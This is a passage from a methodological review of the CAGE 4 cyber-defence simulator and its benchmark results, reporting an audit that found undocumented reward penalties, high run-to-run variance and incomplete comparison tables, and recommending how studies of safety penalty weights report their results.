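Teams with similar total scores can behave very differently. The two teams of Singh and colleagues mentioned earlier scored −180 and −182, but only 27% of the first team's recoveries (restoring a machine or removing malicious processes from it) were on compromised machines, compared with 61% of the second team's.

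The first team recovered more infected machines but also disrupted more healthy ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the total score. An operator who can't tolerate downtime would prefer the second team. However, the second team's higher percentage doesn't mean it protected the network better, since a team could reach 100% by recovering one infected machine and ignoring the rest.

### The audit of November 2026

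*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examined the simulator and the two trained defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. These are KEEP, from the Cybermonic team, which represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert, from Singh and colleagues, in which a hand-written rule chooses among several trained policies. The audit closely reproduced both published scores. KEEP scored −191.3, against a published −193.7, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.3, against a published −129.5.

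The simulator subtracts one point every time a defender requests a Restore. The reward tables in the challenge's documentation don't list this deduction, but it accounts for much of the score. The figures below come from one set of 100 episodes.

| Points per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | −187.3 | −136.4 | 50.9 |
| Charge for Restores | −77.5 | −37.2 | 40.3 |
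| Everything else | −109.9 | −99.2 | 10.6 |

The penalty for Restores makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss, 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's, and four fifths of the gap between them. Most of H-MARL Expert's lead therefore comes from requesting fewer Restores. The penalty is reasonable, because a Restore takes a machine out of service, but a reader who knows only the documented rewards would conclude instead that H-MARL Expert is much better at keeping attackers out and services running.

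If a defender requests a new action while its previous one is still running, the simulator discards the request without an error message but still subtracts the point if the request was a Restore. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both avoid this by checking whether they are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its score fell from −136.4 to −282.4, even though the actions carried out on the network were identical at every step of all 100 episodes.

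This fault may also have affected Castro and colleagues' language-model defenders. The simulator discards requests for an analysis made while the model is still setting up a decoy. The prompt gave the model no way to wait, and in one episode 101 of its 499 recorded decisions were such requests.

### Chance in the CAGE scores

The challenge's test script fixes the random seed of the simulated network but not that of the policy, which chooses its actions at random according to its learned probabilities. Running the same defender on the same 100 episodes therefore gives a different score each time. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on each episode. The standard deviation was 59.4 points between runs of the same episode and 21.0 between episodes. The share of the variance that comes from the policy's own random choices, including everything that follows from them,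 is

59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) = 88.9%

with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%.

An average over 100 episodes therefore has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, telling them apart reliably would take roughly 1,400 episodes per entry.

Making the policy deterministic can make it perform worse. When KEEP always took its most probable action, its score fell from −187 to −552. A policy can behave very differently once it stops choosing at random. For example, the executor that executes with probability 0.51 would always execute. A paper should state which version it tested, and an operator should deploy that version.

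Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues fixed some faults in KEEP's training program and trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds. The average scores were −317, −219 and −190, a spread of 127 points due to chance in training alone. Only one of the three runs matched the published score.

### What the comparison tables left out

The audit also examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results, the official leaderboard and four from papers of 2026. Rice and colleagues looked for four pieces of information that a fair comparison needs:

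- which trained policy and code produced the score
- how the researchers sampled the policy's actions, over how many episodes, and how widely the results varied
- what they scored, by which rule and in which scenario
- which attacker the defenders faced

None of the five tables gives all four. The table for the HC-MARL method compares a team of seven defenders with teams of five. It also includes the weaker of Singh and colleagues' two methods, which scored −181.6, but omits the stronger one, H-MARL Expert, whose score of −129.5 was better than either HC-MARL result.

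The choice of reference defenders also introduces a bias. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition, but it is the best entry researchers could run because none of the four teams above it released its code or trained policies. Beating KEEP therefore doesn't show that a method would beat those four teams' entries.

The share of recoveries scored as correct depends on the counting rule. Of KEEP's Restores, 45.6% were on machines that were actually compromised, but the figure rises to 71.6% if any machine with an unresolved alert counts as a correct target. One of the five tables gives 61% for KEEP and 71% for its own new method but doesn't define a correct recovery, so readers can't tell whether the new method targets machines more accurately.

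The choice of attacker affects the results most. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker that concentrates on disrupting services and returns to machines it already controls. Against this attacker, KEEP's score fell to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's to −843, about six times their usual losses. The penalty for Restores made up only 6.6% and 4.9% of those losses, respectively. A defender that does well against the standard attacker partly by restoring less might therefore do badly against this one.

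The audit covers one simulator and two trained defenders, so other benchmarks may not have the same faults. They could be audited the same way, by recording each request, what the simulator did with it and every term of the reward.

### What a study of penalty weights should report

A study of penalty weights should first make λ interpretable by stating what counts as one unit of cost, how it combines the agents' rewards and costs, and whether it rescales either during training. If it uses a multiplier, it should show how the multiplier changes during training as well as its final value.

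Researchers should then train the same team with a range of safety penalty weights (λ), from zero up to a weight so large that the team stops working. Comparing each result with the one at λ = 0 shows how much less work the team does under the penalty. Spacing the weights by a roughly constant factor, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, covers a wide range with few runs, and researchers can add more weights wherever behaviour changes suddenly.

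For each weight, the study should count the four possible outcomes of an episode. An invented sweep might look like this:

| λ | Completed, no violation | Completed, violation | Not completed, no violation | Not completed, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 55% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

At λ = 50 the team has no violations, mostly because it doesn't do its task. A table of violation rates alone would make this setting look best. The study should also report each kind of violation separately, so that readers can weight them by their own priorities.

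Every weight needs several training runs, and the study should report each run as well as the average. Near a threshold, some runs may produce teams that execute every request and others teams that execute none, so an average completion rate of 50% may not match any actual team. Three runs can easily miss occasional failures. If training collapses one time in five, three runs will all succeed about half the time, while ten will all succeed only 11% of the time.

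Estimating a low violation rate takes many test episodes. If a team has no violations in 300 independent episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

Security studies also need attackers that were not used in training or in choosing λ. Some should differ in how often they attack, since this changes the threshold for λ. Others should differ in method, as the attacker in the audit did. At least one should learn from the finished team's responses. The study should report the four outcomes separately for each attacker, because an average across attackers could hide one that succeeds almost every time.
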